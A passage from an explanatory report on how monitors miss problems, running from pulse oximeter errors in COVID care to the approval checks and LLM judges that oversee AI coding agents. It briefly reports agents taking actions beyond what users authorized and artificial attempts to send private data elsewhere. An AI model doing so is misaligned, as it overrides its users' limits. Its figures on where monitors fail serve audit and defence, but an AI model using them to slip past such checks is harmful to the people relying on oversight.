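Transfers to intensive care are a second example. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* compared 748 adults with COVID-19 when a large teaching hospital moved them to intensive care. Their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but their median arterial saturation was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in patients recorded as Black or Mixed, and 91.6% in patients recorded as Indian or Pakistani. This pattern fits staff waiting for the same oximeter reading in every patient. If some groups had simply come to hospital later in their illness, their oximeter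 readings would probably have been lower too.

These patients also had a visible warning sign in their breathing rate, which staff could have counted without any device. White patients averaged 26 breaths a minute, Indian or Pakistani patients 30, and Black or Mixed patients 31. The records don't show whether anyone noticed the faster breathing and decided to wait, and they leave out patients who needed intensive care but were never admitted to it.

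### Delayed treatment for COVID-19

*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these studies to follow patients from a wrong reading to delayed treatment. During the pandemic, American guidelines called for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and dexamethasone, a steroid, when a patient's saturation fell below 94%, so a misreading near that threshold could determine whether a patient qualified. The researchers used records from 186 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, an American chain, and found 24,504 patients with an oximeter reading within ten minutes of an arterial sample.

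After adjustment for illness and other differences, oximeters overestimated saturation by 0.93 points more in Black patients than in White patients, and by 0.49 points more in Hispanic patients than in White patients. Occult hypoxemia, defined here as an arterial saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, occurred at least once in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients.

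The treatment analysis covered a smaller group of 8,635 patients who arrived after July 1, 2020, when evidence for both drugs was available, with an oximeter reading of at least 94% and no extra oxygen. Fawzy and colleagues called a patient's need "unrecognized" if the first arterial sample showed less than 94% while the oximeter showed 94% or more, and "recognized" if both were below 94%.

The odds of an unrecognized need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.72), and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients (1.01 to 1.39). Odds are the share of patients with an outcome divided by the share without it. If a hypothetical 30% of White patients had an unrecognized need, an odds ratio of 1.46 would mean that about 38% of Black patients had one. The comparison appears to include patients whose oxygen was fine, so, like the Michigan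 figures, it does not compare miss rates.

The researchers then measured how long patients with low arterial oxygen waited for either drug.

| Group | Median wait, need unrecognized | Median wait, need recognized | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 0.88 (0.72–1.07) |
| Hispanic | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 0.83 (0.71–0.96) |
| White | 7.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.96 (0.85–1.10) |
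| All patients | 7.3 hours | 6.5 hours | 0.90 (0.83–0.98) |

A hazard ratio of 0.90 means that, at any given moment, an untreated patient with an unrecognized need was 10% less likely to start treatment than one with a recognized need. The delay looks longer for Black and Hispanic patients, but a statistical test did not find that the effect of a misreading differed by race. The data are therefore compatible with staff responding to a reassuring number the same way for every patient. In that case, Black patients would lose more time as a group because they have more wrong readings. More than 43% of the patients with an unrecognized need were White, so a hospital that focused only on its Black patients would overlook many of the people affected.

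The odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.41 times as high for patients with an unrecognized need as for those with a recognized need (1.39 to 4.18). Their odds of death were 0.84 times as high (0.71 to 1.01) and their stays were 1.4 days shorter, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

A delay of 48 minutes seems unlikely to have more than doubled readmissions, and the estimate rests on few cases. Fawzy and colleagues report readmission rates of 2% among 3,226 patients who received treatment and 3.7% among 273 who never did, or about 75 people in total. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether late treatment or something else was responsible.

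### Why hospital records can't settle the cause

The comparison between recognized and unrecognized need mixes the oximeter's error with the severity of the illness. An oximeter can easily read 94% when a patient's true saturation is 93%, but it seldom does when the true saturation is 80%. The unrecognized group therefore probably had milder oxygen shortages, which would make staff less hurried and deaths less common even if nobody looked at the oximeter. The models adjusted for age, sex, weight and other illnesses, but not for arterial saturation.

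When analysing deaths, readmissions and length of stay, Fawzy and colleagues also adjusted for how ill each patient was at their sickest. This helps to separate mild cases from severe ones, but it can hide harm. If late treatment makes patients sicker and some die as a result, comparing only patients who became equally sick removes part of the delay's effect on deaths.

A better comparison would use patients with the same arterial saturation, say 92%, and compare those whose oximeters showed 93% with those whose oximeters showed 94%. Much of the difference between such readings is random scatter, so patients would be divided almost at random. Any difference in treatment would then come mostly from the displayed reading. Finding enough such patients in each racial group would require a very large set of records.

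The way patients were selected probably makes the measured delay too short. Every patient in the treatment analysis had an arterial test, which is how staff discover that an oximeter is wrong. In the formula's terms, the selected patients had an unusually high s, and 92% of those with low oxygen eventually received a drug. Only 54% of the otherwise eligible patients had a usable pair of readings. Fawzy and colleagues suspect that people with falsely high readings and no blood test did worse, but nobody can count them from these records.

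The patients who did have tests were also extremely ill. About 46% of the 8,635 died in hospital or left for hospice care. A delay might matter more or less for them than for someone at an earlier stage.

Studies of mortality disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, examined 87,971 patients in five databases and found higher mortality and more organ damage among patients whose low oxygen the oximeter had missed. But people with very low oxygen are more likely to die whether or not the oximeter detects it. To show that the misreading causes deaths, researchers have to compare patients whose low oxygen was missed with equally ill patients whose oximeters were right. Fawzy and colleagues came closer to that comparison, but they used a milder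 cut-off and could not track deaths after discharge.

Falsely high readings probably reduce or delay treatment, since the hospital studies found the same pattern in oxygen flow, transfers and drugs. The studies are much weaker evidence of how many patients suffer lasting harm.

### Fewer breathing events in sleep studies

An oximeter can also affect treatment by changing a diagnosis. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly at night. Doctors grade its severity by the number of these events per hour, and many sleep laboratories count an event only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen.

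*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026), based on a press release from Mass General Brigham, describes a study of this practice published in November 2026. The researchers identified breathing events from airflow in two large American cohorts and checked how many also met the common requirement of a 4-point fall in oxygen. The share that did was 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

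This would happen only if the device responded too weakly to a change in oxygen, as the experimental oximeter did on the dark skin of pigs. If it registered only 90% of each change, a true fall of 4.4 points would appear as 3.96, and the laboratory would not count the event. A device that always read 1.5 points too high would not cause this, because the error would cancel when one reading was subtracted from another.

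A 20% undercount can move a patient into a milder category. Doctors commonly call sleep apnea moderate starting at 15 events an hour. A patient whose true count is 18 would get a count of 14.4 and a diagnosis of mild apnea, for which a doctor might not recommend a breathing machine.

Oximeter error is one possible explanation, but oxygen might also really fall less during these events in some people, for instance because the events are shorter. To test this, the researchers also scored severity by the heart's response to each event, which doesn't depend on the oxygen reading, and found no comparable racial difference. That score also predicted heart disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores were not statistically significant predictors. These results make a measurement problem more likely, though the heart's response is not a reference standard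 for oxygen. The researchers counted events, so it is unknown how many patients went untreated.

### A risk score that doctors could overrule

Doctors who use an oximeter often have little other information, but those in a 2019 *Science* study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much more. A large American hospital used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a program that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The program enrolled only a small share of patients. The software automatically identified those in the top 3% of scores as candidates and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received further information about each patient and decided whether the program would help.

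The developers trained the score to predict the cost of care. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so their scores made them look healthier than they were. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off instead of 17.7%.

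To see how far doctors corrected the score, the researchers compared actual enrollment, in which about 19% of patients were Black, with two simulations. In the first, they kept the number of patients enrolled at each level of risk but chose the individuals at random, as if the doctors had added nothing. About 18% of those patients were Black. In the second, they chose the patients at each level who were likely to have the most chronic illnesses, and about 27% were Black.

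Human judgment thus closed roughly a tenth of the gap between the two simulations. The doctors had medical records and often knew the patients, so a lack of information can explain only part of why the correction was so small. However, enrollment also depended on which patients accepted the offer and how many places staff had to fill. The result therefore measures how well the whole process corrected the score, and doctors may have recommended more Black patients than eventually joined.

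### How often people step in with a coding agent

Companies that sell AI agents can observe interventions directly, because the software records each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses such records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to track how supervision changes as people gain experience. Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default to approve most commands and file changes.

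New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

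That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption is not always a correction. In the company's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who already had enough to continue on their own. So an overseer might interrupt more often and still catch few dangerous actions.

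On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. An AI model identified human involvement from the records and tended to overcount it, so both figures are upper limits. Some customers may also review the work later, which the records would not show. In Claude Code, however, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex.

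A lower rate of involvement on complex work would be worrying if people were also missing more errors there. We can't tell whether they are, because the figures don't include error rates by complexity. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts about 400,000 sessions into nine kinds of work, such as fixing code, operating software and analyzing data. But the approval and interruption rates come from the earlier report, which breaks them down by experience and complexity, not by kind of work, so nobody can yet use them to check whether overseers step in least where their monitors are weakest.

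Less intervention can also accompany better results. Each instruction led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice sessions, and the expert sessions succeeded more often. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who step in less as a tool improves may be judging it correctly.

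### Why a high approval rate is not enough

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gives an earlier figure of 93%. A careful overseer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people click without looking. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of prompts, so a person who approves 97% is rejecting about 30 times as many as safety requires. That person's approval rate would be 97% whether or not the dangerous prompt was among those rejected.

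People also don't approve everything an agent gives them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a shell command, or they may want something different. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a separate project with outside researchers, in which a Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

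Showing over-reliance requires cases where the right answer was to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that a long run of harmless requests leads people to stop reading.

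This is much better evidence than the 97% figure, but the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have cared less than a real owner would. Anthropic also published the result to support a new product, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check also has a miss rate that varies by type of action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and 5.7% of artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. If the check blocks everything it flags and there is no human backup, the intervention rates are 83% and 94.3%, a gap of 11.3 points. If a person also reviewed every action the check allowed, and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the gap would narrow to 9.8 points.

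The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets differ in the kind of danger and also in whether the actions are real or artificial.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, people choose which mode to use and may use manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

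### Interventions that nobody needed

False alarms have the opposite effect. If f is the false alarm rate, and a and s have the same meaning as before, then

unnecessary intervention rate = f × a + (1 − f) × s

In the earlier oximeter example, the false alarm rate at a healthy saturation of 96% was 21.2% when readings had no systematic error and 8.1% when they were 1.5 points too high. This example extends it to 1,000 patients with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin. In each group, 100 patients have a true saturation of 91% and need help, while 900 are at 96% and don't. Staff act on 95% of alarms and in 10% of cases without an alarm.

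| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low oxygen who get help, of 100 | 85 | 72 |
| Healthy patients who get unnecessary help, of 900 | 252 | 152 |

The group with darker skin receives more than 110 fewer interventions, but about 100 of those would have been unnecessary. Comparing only total interventions would greatly overstate how much needed care this group lost, which is help for 13 or 14 more patients. The group is still worse off overall if a missed problem does more than about seven times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention. This seems likely when the unnecessary intervention is a second look at the patient, and less certain when it is an invasive procedure.

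None of the hospital studies above counted unnecessary treatments, and differences in treatment rates can't reveal them. Healio (2024) describes a study of about 38,000 patients, most of whom received oxygen through nasal prongs. After adjustment, rates of ventilator use for Hispanic, Black and Asian patients were 70%, 78% and 82% of the rate for White patients, but death rates were similar in all groups. Some White patients may have received ventilation they didn't need, or other patients may have been denied a benefit that death rates don't measure. Oximeter errors could contribute to either, but so could doctors' habits and patients' wishes.

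In content moderation, deference widens the gap in wrongful deletions. In the earlier example of two dialects, a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts in one and 10% in the other. If staff remove 95% of flagged posts and 1% of the rest, they delete 5.7% of harmless posts in the first dialect and 10.4% in the second. Staff who deferred less and removed only half of the flagged posts would cut the gap from 4.7 percentage points to about 2.5, but they would also leave up more abusive posts.

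False alarms can look like successes when nobody reviews them. Anthropic reports that its automated check blocks something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A typical Claude Code session contains about 40 actions, some of which never reach the check. If 20 of them did, false alarms alone would cause at least one block in 7.7% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁰). Most of Gusto's blocks could therefore be mistakes, unless false alarms there were rarer than in the tests or concentrated in a few sessions.

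Repeated false alarms in one kind of work could bring back the problem the automated check was meant to solve. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A user whose legitimate work keeps setting off the check would then face a series of mostly harmless prompts. After 50 such prompts, the paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in 20.

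## Finding a monitor's misses when only flagged cases are checked

Hospital staff draw arterial blood mostly when something already looks wrong, and engineers read an AI agent's transcript mostly for the same reason. As a result, most of the monitor's misses go uncounted.

Checking only flagged cases causes a distortion that researchers who test medical devices call verification bias. They usually report a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real problems it flags (one minus the miss rate), and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it passes (one minus the false alarm rate). Among flagged cases, every real problem is one the monitor caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% however many it missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that specificity looks too low, because nobody counts the harmless cases the monitor correctly passed.

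*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the result is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per milliliter, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. This flaw, called verification bias, has been common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. Those reviews are old, but routine hospital records still come from selective checking.

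Selective checking can also differ between groups. In the COVID-19 records that Fawzy and colleagues analyzed for delays in treatment, the median time to a patient's first arterial measurement was 6.2 hours for Black patients, 7.4 hours for White patients and 11.8 hours for Hispanic patients. If a patient's oxygen ran low and recovered before that first sample, the records don't show it. Differences in recorded misses therefore reflect both the device's error and the staff's testing habits. Even an arterial sample can't always be used to check the oximeter, because about 40% of the 40,738 patients with an arterial result had no oximeter reading within ten minutes of one.

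### Estimating the misses that nobody saw

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published what became the standard correction. Auditors check some of the unflagged cases against the reference standard, work out what share of them are real problems, and assume that the same share holds for the unflagged cases they didn't check:

corrected sensitivity = real problems flagged ÷ (real problems flagged + unflagged cases × share of checked unflagged cases that are real problems)

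The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 cases. Auditors check every flagged case and a random tenth of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 100 | 100 |
| Real problems among them | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged cases | 900 | 900 |
| Unflagged cases checked | 90 | 90 |
| Real problems found among those 90 | 2 | 6 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 ÷ 82 = 98% | 80 ÷ 86 = 93% |
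| Estimated real problems among all 900 | 20 | 60 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 80 ÷ 140 = 57% |

Without the correction, the monitor's sensitivity seems excellent in both groups, and the gap between them is less than 5 points. With it, the gap is about 23 points. The correction also raises specificity from about 81% to 98% in both groups, so a hospital that relied on the raw figures would worry about false alarms when its main problem was misses.

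The calculation depends on how the auditors choose the 90 cases. If a nurse orders blood tests for the patients who look worst, real problems will be more common among them than among the other 810, and multiplying by ten will overestimate the number of misses. An engineer who reads only short transcripts could underestimate it if most misses are in long ones. When the reasons for checking are on record, auditors can still do the calculation separately for each reason. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients who have had several screening tests, whose combined results determine who gets the reference standard.

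Small samples also make the corrected estimates imprecise. For group A, a 95% confidence interval around 2 in 90 runs from about 0.6% to 7.7%, which puts the corrected sensitivity anywhere from 53% to 94%. For group B, the range is 39% to 74%. These ranges overlap, so 90 checks per group are too few to establish that the monitor is worse for group B. A random 90 cases from group A also have about a 12% chance of including none of its 20 missed problems, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* draws the conclusion in its title from simulations of this situation, in which auditors find few misses.

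Auditors sometimes check unflagged cases less rigorously than flagged ones, which makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on an absence of clots during follow-up. A software company would risk the same overestimates if people read the flagged transcripts and a language model read the rest, especially if that model had the same weaknesses as the monitor.

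### Random review of AI transcripts

An auditor can look for a monitor's misses by reading unflagged AI agent transcripts, chosen at random and separately for each language or kind of task. This can be done weeks later because the transcripts don't change, unlike a patient's arterial blood, which has to be sampled at the time.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a full review of this kind for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, scored each test conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch. Human reviewers who read the same conversations in full confirmed 23 defects.

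In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 125 of those conversations. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the step at which the agent confirms an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. An audit therefore has to test the output that reaches the overseer, because the judge's notes don't help if they stay in a log.

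Misses also varied with the kind of defect. The judge caught some errors visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, but seldom caught those that required comparing several turns. In one test, the customer asked about the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge had to remember what was in the cart to assess the reply. Zhang and colleagues tested their own small company's product on generated conversations, and much of the failure was a wiring fault, so their figures are weak evidence of how well language models judge in general.

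Random review is more efficient if auditors read a larger share of the cases that scored close to the threshold, provided they know each case's chance of selection. Suppose a monitor leaves 900 transcripts unflagged, 100 with scores just below the threshold and 800 with low scores. An auditor reads 50 of the 100 and finds 5 real problems, then reads 40 of the 800 and finds 1. Each of the 5 counts as 2 misses and the 1 counts as 20, for an estimated total of 30. Reading only the near-threshold cases would have given an estimate of 10. The estimate of 30 is imprecise, however, because two thirds of it comes from one transcript.

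An audit sample has to include actions that never reach the monitor. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code, for example, allows a fixed list of harmless tools and most edits to a project's own files without sending them to its classifier. An auditor who sampled only the classifier's verdicts would never see a dangerous edit that skipped the classifier.

### When the reviewers make mistakes

Human reviewers are the usual reference standard for AI monitors, but they also make mistakes. In a later batch of conversations with the ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. A second step tried to refute each one, confirming 85 and explicitly rejecting 22.

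Even a small rate of wrong labels matters when few unflagged cases are real problems. The 90 unflagged cases that auditors checked in group A contained 2 real problems and 88 harmless cases. If reviewers wrongly labeled 2% of the harmless cases as problems, they would report nearly 4 misses instead of 2, and the corrected sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 68%. Rereading every apparent miss takes little work and would remove most of this error. It wouldn't find real problems that reviewers had labeled harmless, which make the monitor look better than it is.

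An audit should report how often its reviewers agreed on which transcripts were problems, not just their overall agreement, which can be high even when they disagree about most of the problems. If two reviewers each label 5% of transcripts as problems and give the same label to 94% of all transcripts, then both chose "problem" for only 2% of transcripts, while at least one chose it for 8%. They agreed on just a quarter of the transcripts that either considered a problem. If reviewers agree less in one language than in another, some of the apparent gap in the monitor's miss rate may come from the reviewers.

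### Planting cases with known answers

When real problems are rare, random review finds very few. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious problem and the monitor catches 80% of them, an auditor must read about 5,000 unflagged transcripts, on average, to find one miss. Planting problems in the monitor's input is much faster because the tester already knows which transcripts contain them.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows how a planted set of known problems can reveal misses that people don't catch. Paid testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. An auditor without the full list might have judged the check by the 143 commands that people refused. The check blocked 137 of those, which suggests a miss rate of 4%, but it missed 116 of all 1,053, or 11%. The commands that people refused were easier for the check to recognize, so a test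 set made only from those would have understated the miss rate by more than half.

People and the automated check often missed the same commands, so a human reviewer may catch little of what the check lets through. Of the 116 commands that the check would have allowed, people refused only 6, or about 5%. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the errors were independent, would predict about 16.

Planted cases also let testers control the size of each group. They can include 300 harmful requests in Igbo and 300 in English, even though a random sample of real traffic might contain almost none in Igbo. Speakers of each language should write the cases, because translated examples can be mislabeled. Testers can then report a separate miss rate for each combination of language and task, including those where real problems are too rare to find by random sampling.

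Planted problems may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check against some of them, Apollo tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret mattered because a developer can tune a check to block known examples without making it better at blocking new ones. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

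### How many real problems each group needs

A monitor may still miss problems even if an audit finds no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent real problems is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n, so statisticians take 3 ÷ n as the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with finding none.

| Real problems tested, with none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
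|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

(For 15 and 30 problems, the table gives the exact values, which are slightly lower than 3 ÷ n.)

The rule applies to each group separately. If a test contains 300 real problems, only 15 of them in a rare language, and the monitor catches them all, the result supports a miss rate below about 1% overall but only below 18% for that language. Supporting the 1% figure in each of ten languages would take 300 real problems per language, or 3,000 in total, and more if the monitor missed any.

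Auditors can easily confuse the share of unflagged cases that are misses with the miss rate, which is the share of real problems the monitor fails to flag. An auditor who reads 300 of 10,000 unflagged cases and finds nothing wrong has shown that fewer than about 1% of unflagged cases are misses, which still allows about 100 misses. If the monitor flagged 80 real problems, its miss rate could be as high as 100 ÷ 180, or 56%. To support a miss rate below 1%, the auditor needs 300 cases that are known to be real problems, which is another reason to plant them.

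### Correcting the rate that an LLM judge reports

Companies often use an LLM judge to estimate how common a problem is, for example the share of an agent's transcripts that contain a serious mistake. The share that the judge flags, p, combines the problems it catches with its false alarms:

p = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

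true rate = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge might flag 12% of transcripts in each of two languages, with a specificity of 95% in both. If its sensitivity is 90% in the first language, the true rate of serious mistakes there is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%. If its sensitivity is 60% in the second, the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.55, or 12.7%. A dashboard would show 12% for both, although serious mistakes are about 1.5 times as common in the second language. Using the average sensitivity of 75% wouldn't help, because the formula would give 10% for both.

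The correction doesn't work for a monitor that flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues found with their ordering agent. When p and sensitivity are both zero and there are no false alarms, the formula divides zero by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method, notes that the Rogan-Gladen formula requires a judge that does better than random guessing.

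### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. They assume that people have labeled m₁ real problems and m₀ harmless cases to measure the judge's errors, and that the judge has then scored n new cases. If t is the corrected rate, its standard error is approximately

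√[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 10,000 transcripts scored in each language and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% intervals in the example are 8.2% plus or minus 4.7 points for the first language and 12.7% plus or minus 7.2 points for the second. (Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples.) The intervals overlap, so even the corrected figures don't establish that the second language has more mistakes. Having the judge score a million transcripts would hardly narrow the intervals, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

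Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the labels on harmless cases. Harmless transcripts are so common that a small error in the estimated false alarm rate changes the result more than a large error in sensitivity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels. For the 90% judge, it gives about five harmless cases for every real problem. Dividing the same 200 labels this way would narrow the judge's interval from plus or minus 4.7 points to plus or minus 3.8. An auditor who wants the monitor's miss rate should instead label as many real problems as possible.

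In simulations with 200 labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. But a corrected judge can give a more variable estimate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample of answers, without any judge. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, because none of the judges was accurate enough.

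Prediction-powered inference also combines a judge with human labels. It corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts, and people label a random 500 of the 10,000. If the judge flagged 60 of those 500 and people found problems in 45, the judge overstated the rate in the sample by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%.

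Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this method gives less variable estimates than the Rogan-Gladen formula. They also examined a refinement called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate in all other cases − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. When λ is 1, the formula gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge is nearly useless, λ falls toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula has no such protection against a poor judge, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

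Prediction-powered inference needs a random labeled sample, however, and its estimate can be far off if the labeled cases come from a test set with planted problems. Suppose half of the labeled cases are real problems and the judge has the 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier example. It will flag 32.5% of these cases, 17.5 points below the true 50%. The method then adds 17.5 points to the 12% that the judge flags in ordinary traffic, giving an estimate of 29.5%, more than twice the true 12.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it stays correct when problems are more common in the test set than in real use. The formula works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, and they can easily differ if the judge's error varies by language or task.

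### When one correction serves two groups

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied a single correction to a large and varied set of cases. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. In a test set of 164 pairs, it had correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates to get confidence intervals. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates for every pair.

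Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that correcting an LLM judge's marks can make a comparison less accurate if the correction assumes the judge has the same error rates for both models. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan-Gladen formula with the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

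The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so a judge that guesses scores zero and a perfect judge scores one. This judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the lower score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The formula divides by this score, so when the judge is weak, a small mistake in its assumed error rates causes a large mistake in the result.

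Labeling separate samples for each model and using PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the confidence interval didn't include the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its quality differs between models. The same advice applies to comparisons between languages or tasks. If a company corrects its English and Hindi figures with error rates measured only in English, the comparison could be less accurate than one based on the raw figures.

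### What developers publish about their monitors

Anthropic has published several error rates for the check that approves Claude Code's actions. They come from different tests and different versions of the check.

| Test | Number of dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | 5.7% |
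| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after changes to the check | Not given | 7% |

The early version behind the first two rows used one model in two stages. In the first stage, the model gave a quick yes or no, which flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work but missed only 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous ones. In the second stage, the same model reconsidered the flagged actions, reasoning before it decided. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the second stage reviewed only flagged actions, it could remove false alarms but could not catch dangerous actions that the first stage had missed.

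Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure for ordinary use. But the 52 actions were all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test excluded any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed. In the experiment with paid testers, the check did better on commands that people had noticed than on the rest, so the true miss rate for real actions may be higher than 17%.

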